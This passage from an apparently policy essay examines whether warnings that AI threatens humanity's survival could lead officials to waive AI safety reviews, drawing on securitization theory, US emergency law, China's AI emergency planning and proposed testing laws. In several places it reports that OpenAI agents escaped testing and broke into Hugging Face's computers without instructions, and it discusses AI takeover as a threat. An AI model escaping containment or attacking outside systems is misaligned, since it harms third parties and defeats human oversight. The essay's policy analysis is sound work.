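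The nature of the danger makes this more likely. A hurricane arrives and passes, so people know roughly when emergency powers should end. If AI might cause extinction, people will want to act beforehand, and no event will mark the end of the danger, so an official who takes such powers early can always justify keeping them by saying that the worst is still to come.

American law gives presidents extensive emergency powers. In a chapter abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), two law professors write that many of these powers have become "near-blank checks". The powers do have limits. In May, before the government restricted any model, Frazier argued in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that Congress had not written the emergency statutes for vetting AI models before release, and that public anxiety did not justify stretching them.

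A month later, the government used export law instead. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Decisions also moved to a few people close to the president. One of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

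Decisions can move to people with exceptional powers, although in June 2026 they did so because of fear of hackers and foreign armies. It is less clear that those people would then waive safety reviews, since an official who invokes emergency powers out of fear of AI is more likely to shut a model down than to rush it into use. In August, Representative Ted Lieu cited national security when he called for a "kill switch" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

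Whether an official could use a new emergency power to waive safety review depends partly on the statute's wording. An official who may only order a shutdown can't use that power to excuse a model from a test, but one who may take any measure necessary to protect the country from AI could do either. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* examines three proposals that California and Congress put forward in a single week in November 2026, none of them yet law, and finds that they leave the triggers for emergency action undefined. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly object that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

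Governments can also plan for an AI emergency without handing decisions to anyone new. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) looks at China, where authorities are extending their general four-phase emergency system (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to AI. The paper finds that the safety policies of leading AI developers fit the first two phases well, since they call for tests before release and safeguards agreed in advance. If Chinese officials adopted such measures, emergency planning would add safety reviews.

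### The race argument has its own sources

The shift from fearing AI to fearing a rival's AI is easy to find in American politics. In July 2025 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the administration had identified two existential threats, a nuclear-armed Iran and "losing the A.I. arms race". Climate Power's *Trump's Plan to Sabotage America's AI Race*, a campaign group's page that quotes him, says he declared AI itself an existential threat, which is nearly the opposite of what he said.

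The same month, Trump released his AI Action Plan. The Nation (2025) describes him as presenting AI dominance as an existential struggle the country had to win. In September 2026, Lowe Doescher (2026) put this redefinition of the risk in the headline of a *Washington Examiner* column, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*. Lowe Doescher was responding to the AI company heads who had just called for a slowdown.

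Some critics of alarm about AI also warn of catastrophe. The geographer Stephanie Wakefield thinks AI safety has taken over the role climate change played in the 2010s, in which experts announce a catastrophe and then claim authority in humanity's name to prevent it. She fears that safety could be used to justify a surveillance state. Yet in *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) also writes that the "ultimate apocalypse" for America would be losing the frontier, and that watching a rival perform it would be even worse.

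These speakers could have come to see AI development as a race without any influence from safety advocates. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri traces what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. On this view, getting ahead by a month does more for national security than any oversight could. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he quotes OpenAI warning the government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", while Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact, said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

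Abiri attributes the belief mostly to the interests of companies, which prefer to avoid oversight, and politicians, who like a simple story. He also notes that internet platforms were already using foreign competition as an argument against regulating them before the current AI boom. Defence officials have a similar argument from their own history, that an enemy's weapon is always a reason to hurry.

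Some opponents of review rejected the existential warning. SB 1047, the California testing bill that the governor vetoed, would also have required outside audits and a way to shut down the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Eight of the state's members of Congress asked for a veto, complaining that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination. The proposed review failed partly because politicians did not believe the warning.

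Someone could still argue that the warnings made the race argument more persuasive. Losing control of the most powerful technology in history to China would be worse than losing a market, and safety advocates have spent years explaining how powerful AI might be. Futerman makes a version of this charge against Aschenbrenner. The charge is strongest against writers who say that superintelligence could end humanity and that America must therefore build it first, but it is weak against a legislator who asks for audits and never mentions China.

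Officials who believe the original warning may be less receptive to the race argument. UnHerd (2025) divided American security hawks into those who wanted to "accelerate America" and those who wanted to "obstruct China". The more danger officials saw in AI itself, the more they preferred to obstruct China, because beating Beijing to a system that America can't control is pointless. An official who blocks chip exports for this reason doesn't need to cancel safety tests at home. If this pattern holds, advocates who convince officials that AI could escape human control make a waiver of safety review less likely.

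### When review looks like delay

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order, which included safety testing requirements. Three days later, he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to Platformer, this effectively ended the testing requirements.

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order removed a rule for everyone, so it was not quite a waiver, but it had a similar effect on review. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump's decision did not depend on accepting that AI could end humanity, so reviews can disappear without any of the earlier steps in the argument.

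Biden's safety review relied on an emergency law, the Defense Production Act. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* objected that he was stretching the law to regulate an industry without any input from Congress. Because Biden had created the review without Congress, the next president could cancel it the same way. If fear of AI persuaded Biden's officials not to wait for a statute, it helped to create a review that was easy to cancel. But Congress showed no sign of passing such a statute, so the alternative was probably no review at all.

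Statutes have lasted better. SB 53, a later California safety law, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Lehane, 2026, *AI raises the stakes for national security*). Trump had signed an order against state AI laws the previous month, but Mills found four states pressing ahead with theirs in September. The administration still opposes such laws, and The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) describes a policy framework that asks Congress to override state AI safety laws. It also says the 2023 extinction statement has been "shunted aside".

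Whether warnings of catastrophe lead to waived safety review is, for now, mostly a question about the future, because the federal government has few binding AI reviews left to waive outside the military. Its testing arrangement with developers is formally voluntary, and officials who dislike state AI laws want Congress to override those laws for everyone. If Congress creates mandatory reviews after January 2027, the president will have reviews to waive for the first time.

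Exceptional powers have also restricted AI. Before the June withdrawal, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. On the law blog Notice & Comment, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that a government may use such powers for good ends if courts review the measures and the measures expire. They were answering *Unlawful Actions for Good*, in which Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that this position excuses presidents who break the law for purposes the professors like. Advocates who welcomed the restrictions on Mythos have a practical reason to take this criticism seriously, because a later president may consider speeding up AI a good purpose.

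How much a review delays development is partly a factual question. Trump has estimated that America leads China by about a year. A two-month test would use up a sixth of that lead only if all other work stopped during the test, but a company can train its next model while someone tests the last one. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the general assumption that safer development has to be slower. They propose building up the government's abilities now and avoiding heavy regulation in the short term.

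Abiri doubts that a lead in AI is worth much. He cites figures from early 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, skipping a test gives only a very short advantage.

These are good reasons not to waive a review, but they don't show that officials will keep the review. An official who already sees American leadership as a condition of national survival can always say that this month is the decisive one. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration, arguing that once technological primacy is a security imperative, any slowing of American AI looks strategically dangerous.

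### The cost of keeping quiet

An advocate convinced by the five-step argument might decide to stop talking about extinction, but that would also have consequences. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a legislator who had never heard that AI might escape control would have had more trouble seeing why the attack mattered. In making the case for speaking up, Sanders conceded that experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

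Warnings of catastrophe could make waivers more common and still make safety reviews more likely to take place, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that without warnings there is a 20 per cent chance that a legislature requires reviews, and a 10 per cent chance that officials later waive them. The chance that a review takes place is then 18 per cent. If warnings raise the chance of a law to 50 per cent but double the chance of a waiver to 20 per cent, the chance of a review rises to 40 per cent. Warnings would reduce the chance of a review only if they did very little to make the law more likely or made waivers far more common.

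Critics of alarm can fairly answer that these are not the only choices. An advocate can describe what a model did last month and ask for a test without mentioning the end of civilization. The legislators behind the state laws mostly did this. But if other advocates did the same, Burgum, Trump and the companies that lobby them would still talk about the race, and fewer people would explain why winning it might not make anyone safe.

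### Did the warning cause the waiver?

Suppose Congress makes safety tests mandatory in 2027. A year later, the president waives them for one model, quoting a famous scientist on the risk of extinction and adding that only American control of the technology can prevent it. Critics would accuse safety advocates of causing the waiver. The advocates would answer that the president had always wanted it and had only used their warnings to justify it.

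The dates would help show whether the warning led to the waiver. If officials drafted the waiver before they took any interest in extinction, or had campaigned against testing for years, they probably used the warning only to justify a waiver they already wanted. The revocation of Biden's order looks like such a case, except that Trump did not use a warning of extinction to justify it. The best evidence that the warning had an effect would be an official who had defended the tests in writing, then read or heard the scientist's warning and came out for a waiver. That change of mind would be hard to explain in any other way.

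Investigators could also look at what the same officials did in areas where nobody had warned of extinction. The Trump administration has shortened environmental reviews for mines and told the Pentagon to remove barriers to testing and certification. If it waived AI tests at about the same rate, a general dislike of review would explain most of the pattern. Lobbying records would also be relevant, since the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the administration as susceptible to outside interests. If a waiver came soon after a developer asked for it, that would suggest the request led to the waiver.

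Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. When Burgum named two "existential threats," he began by saying that neither was climate change. He was apparently answering environmentalists, who have used the phrase for years, rather than borrowing it from AI safety.

A warning of catastrophe can help bring about a waiver even if the president already wanted one and borrowed the warning's language only to justify it. The law may require a written finding before anyone can grant a waiver, as the 2014 pause on virus research did for its exceptions. The president then has to satisfy government lawyers and perhaps a judge. The warning made the waiver possible if they would have refused a request based only on competition with China, but agreed because eminent scientists had said that humanity's survival was at stake. The evidence would be in the lawyers' memos and the court's opinion. Judges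 usually defer to a president on national security, however, so a claim about China alone would often be enough.

Most of these documents would be hard to get. When the government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the public soon learned a good deal about the order because the company published a statement and one of its customers sued. A developer that received a waiver would have no reason to complain. Mostly the people who requested or signed the waiver would have read it, and outsiders might learn that a test had been skipped only after something went wrong.

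## When to call AI a threat to survival, and how to protect review

Advocates of safety review can't stop a president from quoting them to justify a waiver, but they can choose when to say that survival is at stake. They can also ask legislators to write laws that make waivers hard to grant or hide.

### Floyd's conditions

Most securitization scholars prefer to keep issues out of emergency handling, and many criticize a securitization without asking whether the threat was real. Floyd thinks extraordinary measures are sometimes right, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she set out conditions for when they are. Floyd explains in *Symposium introduction* that she adapted these from the just war tradition, which has tried for centuries to limit when and how states fight. Five conditions govern the start of a securitization, three govern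 its conduct, and three govern its end. For an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will, whether several of these conditions are met depends on facts that experts dispute.

The threat has to be real and sufficiently likely to destroy whatever needs protection, or its essential character. Floyd calls this the just reason, and none of the other conditions can hold without it. A takeover that left everyone alive would still qualify, because a country run by machines would no longer govern itself. The dispute is about probability. OpenAI's agents showed that AI systems can attack outside computers without instructions when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did not show that such systems could hold power over a whole society. Floyd gives no figure for "sufficiently" likely, so whether people think the condition is met will depend on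 whether they put the chance of a takeover at, say, one in ten or one in a million.

Under Floyd's theory, whatever needs protection must also deserve it. Human beings qualify automatically, while a state qualifies only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. Humanity therefore qualifies more easily than any state. A national lead in AI is not the kind of thing that can qualify, so an official could defend it only as a means of protecting the country.

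Securitizing actors must sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting, but outsiders can seldom check their intentions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere even if he would gain from competitors slowing down.

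Proportionality requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the just reason counts. An official who declares an emergency over AI takeover can't count a victory over China as a benefit. But every harm counts, including delays to medicines caused by slower research. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends on how much a given measure would lower the chance of a takeover, which nobody has measured.

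The last condition for starting securitization is that it has a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than less harmful alternatives. An American halt might delay a takeover only briefly if Chinese developers carried on. A decree fails the condition if a testing law would work as well. The United States has never had a binding federal testing law for AI, so there is little evidence about how well one would work.

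Under Floyd's conditions, once a securitization is under way, its measures must address only the threat that prompted it, be the least harmful of the effective options, and respect certain human rights. A waiver of safety review would be hard to justify under the first requirement, because if AI takeover is the threat, releasing a powerful model untested seems more likely to increase it than to reduce it. The official might answer that the real threat is a rival state. But that is a different threat, so the official would have to start again and show that the rival's lead endangered the nation's survival. The conditions make such a switch easy to spot, though they can't prevent it.

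When the threat is gone, officials must end the emergency, preferably in public, withdraw its measures at once and take steps to prevent a relapse. With AI, it is hard to tell when the threat is gone, because people who know how to build a dangerous model will still know how after the first one has been made safe.

The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would use such a list, because they often deny securitizing anything even while they do it and have little time to reflect in a crisis. He is also surprised that she does not require an audience's consent. Floyd left out the traditional demand for a legitimate authority because bodies other than states can securitize too. This is a serious gap in the case of AI, since an unelected company head could meet all her conditions. On the other hand, her conditions are strict, and she accepts that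 no securitization in history may have met them.

An official who meets the conditions may securitize, but usually has no duty to. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter from a later book by Floyd, argues that the duty arises only after less harmful options have been tried and failed. Trying an option gives better evidence than predicting its results, and even a partial success reduces the need for emergency measures. She allows an exception where the evidence is already plain, as when a government under attack by ballistic missiles does not have to try diplomacy first.

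Congress has not yet tried mandatory testing, so by this standard no president has a duty to use emergency powers against AI takeover. Someone who fears a sudden takeover could reply that it resembles the missile, because a failed attempt at regulation might leave no second chance. That reply is strong when a system is already escaping from a laboratory, but much weaker as a reason to skip legislation about models that nobody has built.

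### The price of a security label

Public health officials faced a similar choice over AIDS. Calling it a security threat could attract money and attention, but it also drew in military and intelligence organizations. Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) describes further dangers of "threat-defense" logic. Governments might help other countries only as far as their own interests required. They might treat soldiers and elites first, since those people keep the state secure. And if officials portrayed the illness as an overwhelming threat, they would undo efforts to make it seem a normal part of life.

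Most of this carries over to AI. An agency that tests models for threats to the United States has little reason to check what they could do to banks in Kenya. Officials who give early access to a model that finds software flaws will probably think of their own networks before a small hospital's. Elbe's point about normality also applies. Advocates want testing AI models to become as routine as testing drugs, but it will not feel routine if every test is a matter of national survival.

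The benefits of the label are less certain than they look. President George W. Bush introduced the largest single increase in AIDS funding, a $15 billion programme in 2003, as "a work of mercy", and Congress passed it as a statute. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve the dilemma, but that people who knew about it could use security language in ways that limited the damage. For AI, that might mean using a security argument to win money for testing while asking Congress to give it to a civilian body that publishes its results.

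### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the people who usually speak about existential risk. They call the field's dominant outlook "techno-utopian", meaning that it counts the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Under an influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Most of the field's researchers work at a few elite universities or around San Francisco, and very rich donors pay for much of their work.

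Such a definition matters for safety review because it lets a speaker describe slow technological progress as a threat to humanity. It doesn't support waiving a two-month test, which delays progress without ending it, but a president in a hurry might overlook this. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and advocates could keep the two separate when they speak in public. Far more people can agree that AI should not kill them or take away their right to govern themselves than can agree about settling other planets.

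Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from view. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for each disaster's severity. Causation may run partly the other way, since a government losing control of a disaster has more reason to use those provisions. In their other main example, nuclear weapons, fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let one person order a launch and to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy.

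They want citizens' assemblies and ordinary voters to approve extreme measures. In surveys, the public has often been more cautious than governments, for example about using nuclear weapons. American polls showing large majorities for independent AI standards fit this pattern. An assembly could not decide what to do while a model was escaping, but it could decide in advance what officials may do and for how long.

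### When the disaster never comes

Older theories of emergency government let a leader break the rules in a crisis if the public approves afterwards. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that this works only when people have seen the emergency. A government that acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster cannot show them one. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that could not handle dates after 1999. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster or wasted the money.

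A president who halted an AI training run would face the same argument. The paradox also helps a president who waives a test. If the untested model does no harm, the waiver looks wise, even though that outcome doesn't show that skipping the test was safe.

Slate uses the Talmud's discussion of how to prevent a civilization-scale catastrophe to develop a theory of acting legitimately on foresight. Before using an exceptional power or waiving a test, officials could also write down what the evidence showed, what they expected to happen if they did not act, and what result would change their minds. Critics could then judge the decision by what officials knew when they made it.

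### Four ways out of an emergency

Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, sorted the ways in which issues leave security politics into four types, which can overlap in a real case.

*Change through stabilization* means that two sides stop treating each other as an emergency while the conflict between them continues. Cold War détente is the prototype, and it requires each side to treat the other as legitimate. A modest example in AI is the incident-reporting hotline with China that the White House took steps to set up in 2026, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. American officials who can call Beijing about an escaped model have one less reason to assume the worst. Hansen worries that this type of change preserves the existing order. Détente meant accepting dictatorships, and a hotline likewise lets the AI race continue, because neither government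 has to slow down to use it.

In *replacement*, one threat leaves the security agenda and another takes its place. For example, Turkey eased tensions with Syria and Iran while northern Iraq became a security issue. American AI policy changed in a similar way in 2025, when the threat on the agenda shifted from AI models to a rival. President Trump revoked Biden's testing order and within months was describing AI dominance as an existential struggle.

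Some scholars who follow Schmitt think that every political community needs an enemy, which would mean that one threat is always replaced by another. Hansen answers that replacements differ in kind. Wæver argued that Europeans came to treat their own violent past as the threat, which gave them a reason to restrain themselves. A country could likewise treat its own AI accidents as something never to repeat.

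*Rearticulation* is a political solution to the danger or grievance itself. For example, Denmark and the German states fought two wars over their border in the nineteenth century, but after a referendum in 1920 and decades of careful policy towards minorities, hardly anyone now argues about it. State AI laws are a small step of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Hansen would ask whether the law deals with the original fear of catastrophe. Someone who worries about AI takeover could reasonably say that it doesn't, since developers write the plans themselves.

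*Silencing* removes an issue from discussion without resolving it. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid programmes treated men who had fought as a danger to the peace and paid to help them return to civilian life. They described women who had fought as victims or camp followers, and the women missed out on funding and attention. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and the White House have lost patience with outspoken AI leaders and want them to be quiet.

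Company heads have plenty of other ways to be heard, unlike the women in Sierra Leone. But if their warnings stopped, the danger would drop out of politics with nothing done about it. Hansen doubts that silencing even counts as desecuritization, because the issue never reaches ordinary political bargaining. An advocate who stops talking about survival should therefore have an ordinary policy proposal ready.

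### Who decides, and on what evidence

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare and renew a national emergency, and it does not define "emergency". Congress can vote to end an emergency early, but the president can veto that decision. Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for a foundation that campaigns against the abuse of emergency powers, point to two bills that passed congressional committees in 2023 and 2024. Both would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it.

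Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, propose a test for courts reviewing emergency measures that change society rather than restore what existed before. Judges would ask whether leaders from across the political spectrum supported the measure, whether it put an unfair burden on vulnerable groups, even indirectly, and whether it had an end date. Of three American cases Chachko and Linos examined, only President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passed. President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's border wall failed.

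Schmidt and Kimbrell reply that the Senate had just voted down a rescue for carmakers, and that Bush took the money from a fund meant for financial institutions. They add that fear creates agreement, which fades while the measures remain. Chachko and Linos rely on end dates and the protection of vulnerable groups to deal with this problem. AI poses a further difficulty because rivalry with China is one of the few subjects on which leaders of both American parties often agree, so a president who waived AI testing to stay ahead might well get the support this test requires.

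Another approach is to demand strong evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary would probably have failed this test in June, because other companies' models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

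But the word "imminent" also rules out action against a slower danger, and a judge who waits until a catastrophe is imminent may have only hours left to act. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It also did nothing to make waivers harder to grant, so the government would need a judge's permission to stop a model but might be able to excuse one from a test without anyone's approval.

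China has put more effort into deciding in advance what counts as an emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from a national standards committee, updated in September 2025, that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also set out what to do before, during and after an incident. A separate framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that can stop a model's development or release.

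Because people agree on these triggers beforehand, officials have less need for a visible disaster to justify acting. The existing rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic abilities. Independent review is still missing. Chachko and Linos limit their test to stable democracies with strong courts, which makes sense because an end date does little to restrain a government if no court can enforce it.

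### Slowing down by default

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government can pay for such tools through its normal budget, so the request did not depend on an emergency, though somebody would still have to decide when to use them.

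Amodei's November 2026 essay goes further and proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, under the proposal, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that a 14-day wait already applies inside Anthropic.

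A waiting period has an advantage over an emergency power because it applies without anyone having to declare that survival is at stake. An official who wants an exception has to argue for it. That protects review only if exceptions are hard to get. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and if a Chinese company caught up, a president could cite the same reason for skipping the 90 days.

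Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees can afford audits that would bankrupt a smaller competitor. A law that covered only the most powerful models would reduce this problem but not remove it. Capture is also a reason to worry about waivers, since the best-connected companies are the most likely to get them.

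Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen found OpenAI and Google DeepMind asking for strict limits at the same time. Karpf objects to any self-policing by the industry. His objection applies more strongly to the companies' voluntary promises than to a statute that Congress writes and an agency enforces, even if a company head suggested the statute.

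According to Parekh, Amodei's plan would also set a national minimum and let states add to it. The leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it. State laws matter here because a president who waived a federal test could not normally waive California's.

### A power that can only tighten

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) uses a national security argument to justify additional duties for AI developers. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a safety case arguing that the model does not, for example, pose an unacceptable cyber threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.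 A government agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to strengthen their safeguards. Ortega bases the design on rules for nuclear power, aviation and research with dangerous microbes.

Congress could pass a law that lets officials delay a release, restrict access or order more tests in an emergency, but bars any official from excusing a model from a required test under that law or any other. This proposal is an inference from Ortega's design and from how past waivers happened. Ortega does not propose a ban on waivers.

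The words "or any other" would be essential, because officials can turn to a different statute, as the commerce secretary did in June when he used the export laws. A president could still claim a constitutional power to waive the tests, but courts have long followed Justice Robert Jackson's view that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he or she defies the will of Congress.

Somebody other than the developer would also have to report a breach. Evaluators working inside the company would know if a test had not taken place, and the law could require them to tell Congress. It could also ban a release until a second agency had the test result on file. To stop officials from replacing a hard test with an easy one, the law could let them add tests immediately but remove them only after public notice and comment.

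An official who disliked a company could abuse such a power by burdening it with extra tests, which is close to what some people suspected in June, so courts should be able to review the tightening too. A complete ban on waivers could also occasionally do harm, since hospitals might urgently need a new model that finds and repairs software flaws during a large cyberattack. The law could let a small group of defenders use the model under supervision while the tests continued, and make everyone else wait until they were finished. Without this exception, officials would be tempted to redefine the model so that it needed no test, much as American officials kept the new coronavirus off the list of dangerous microbes in 2020.

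### One danger in three wordings

When a model breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, an advocate could say that AI is escaping human control and that the president must act tonight to save humanity. If listeners accept this, the president and a few advisers decide how to respond. They can act within hours, which will sometimes be necessary. They also decide whether the danger is this model or the similar one a rival may have next month. Frazier warns that no clear event will mark when they should give the power back.

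In the language of riskification, the advocate would say that models able to break into other systems make a loss of control more likely, so developers should test every such model and leave a margin for error. Specialists at an agency would then choose the tests and the threshold, under a law that specified what to look for, and they could act before anyone was hurt. The law would need to require them to publish their reasons whenever they changed the threshold.

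The advocate could instead say that a company's product attacked someone else's computers, and that the company must repair it before selling it. A regulator could order the repair, and the victim could sue. A judge or jury would decide who pays, and nobody would need to decide whether AI threatens extinction. A president could hardly cite a faulty product as a reason to cancel product tests. But this approach works best for harm that has already happened, and it may not cover a model that its developer never sells. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law about products on the market might not have covered them.
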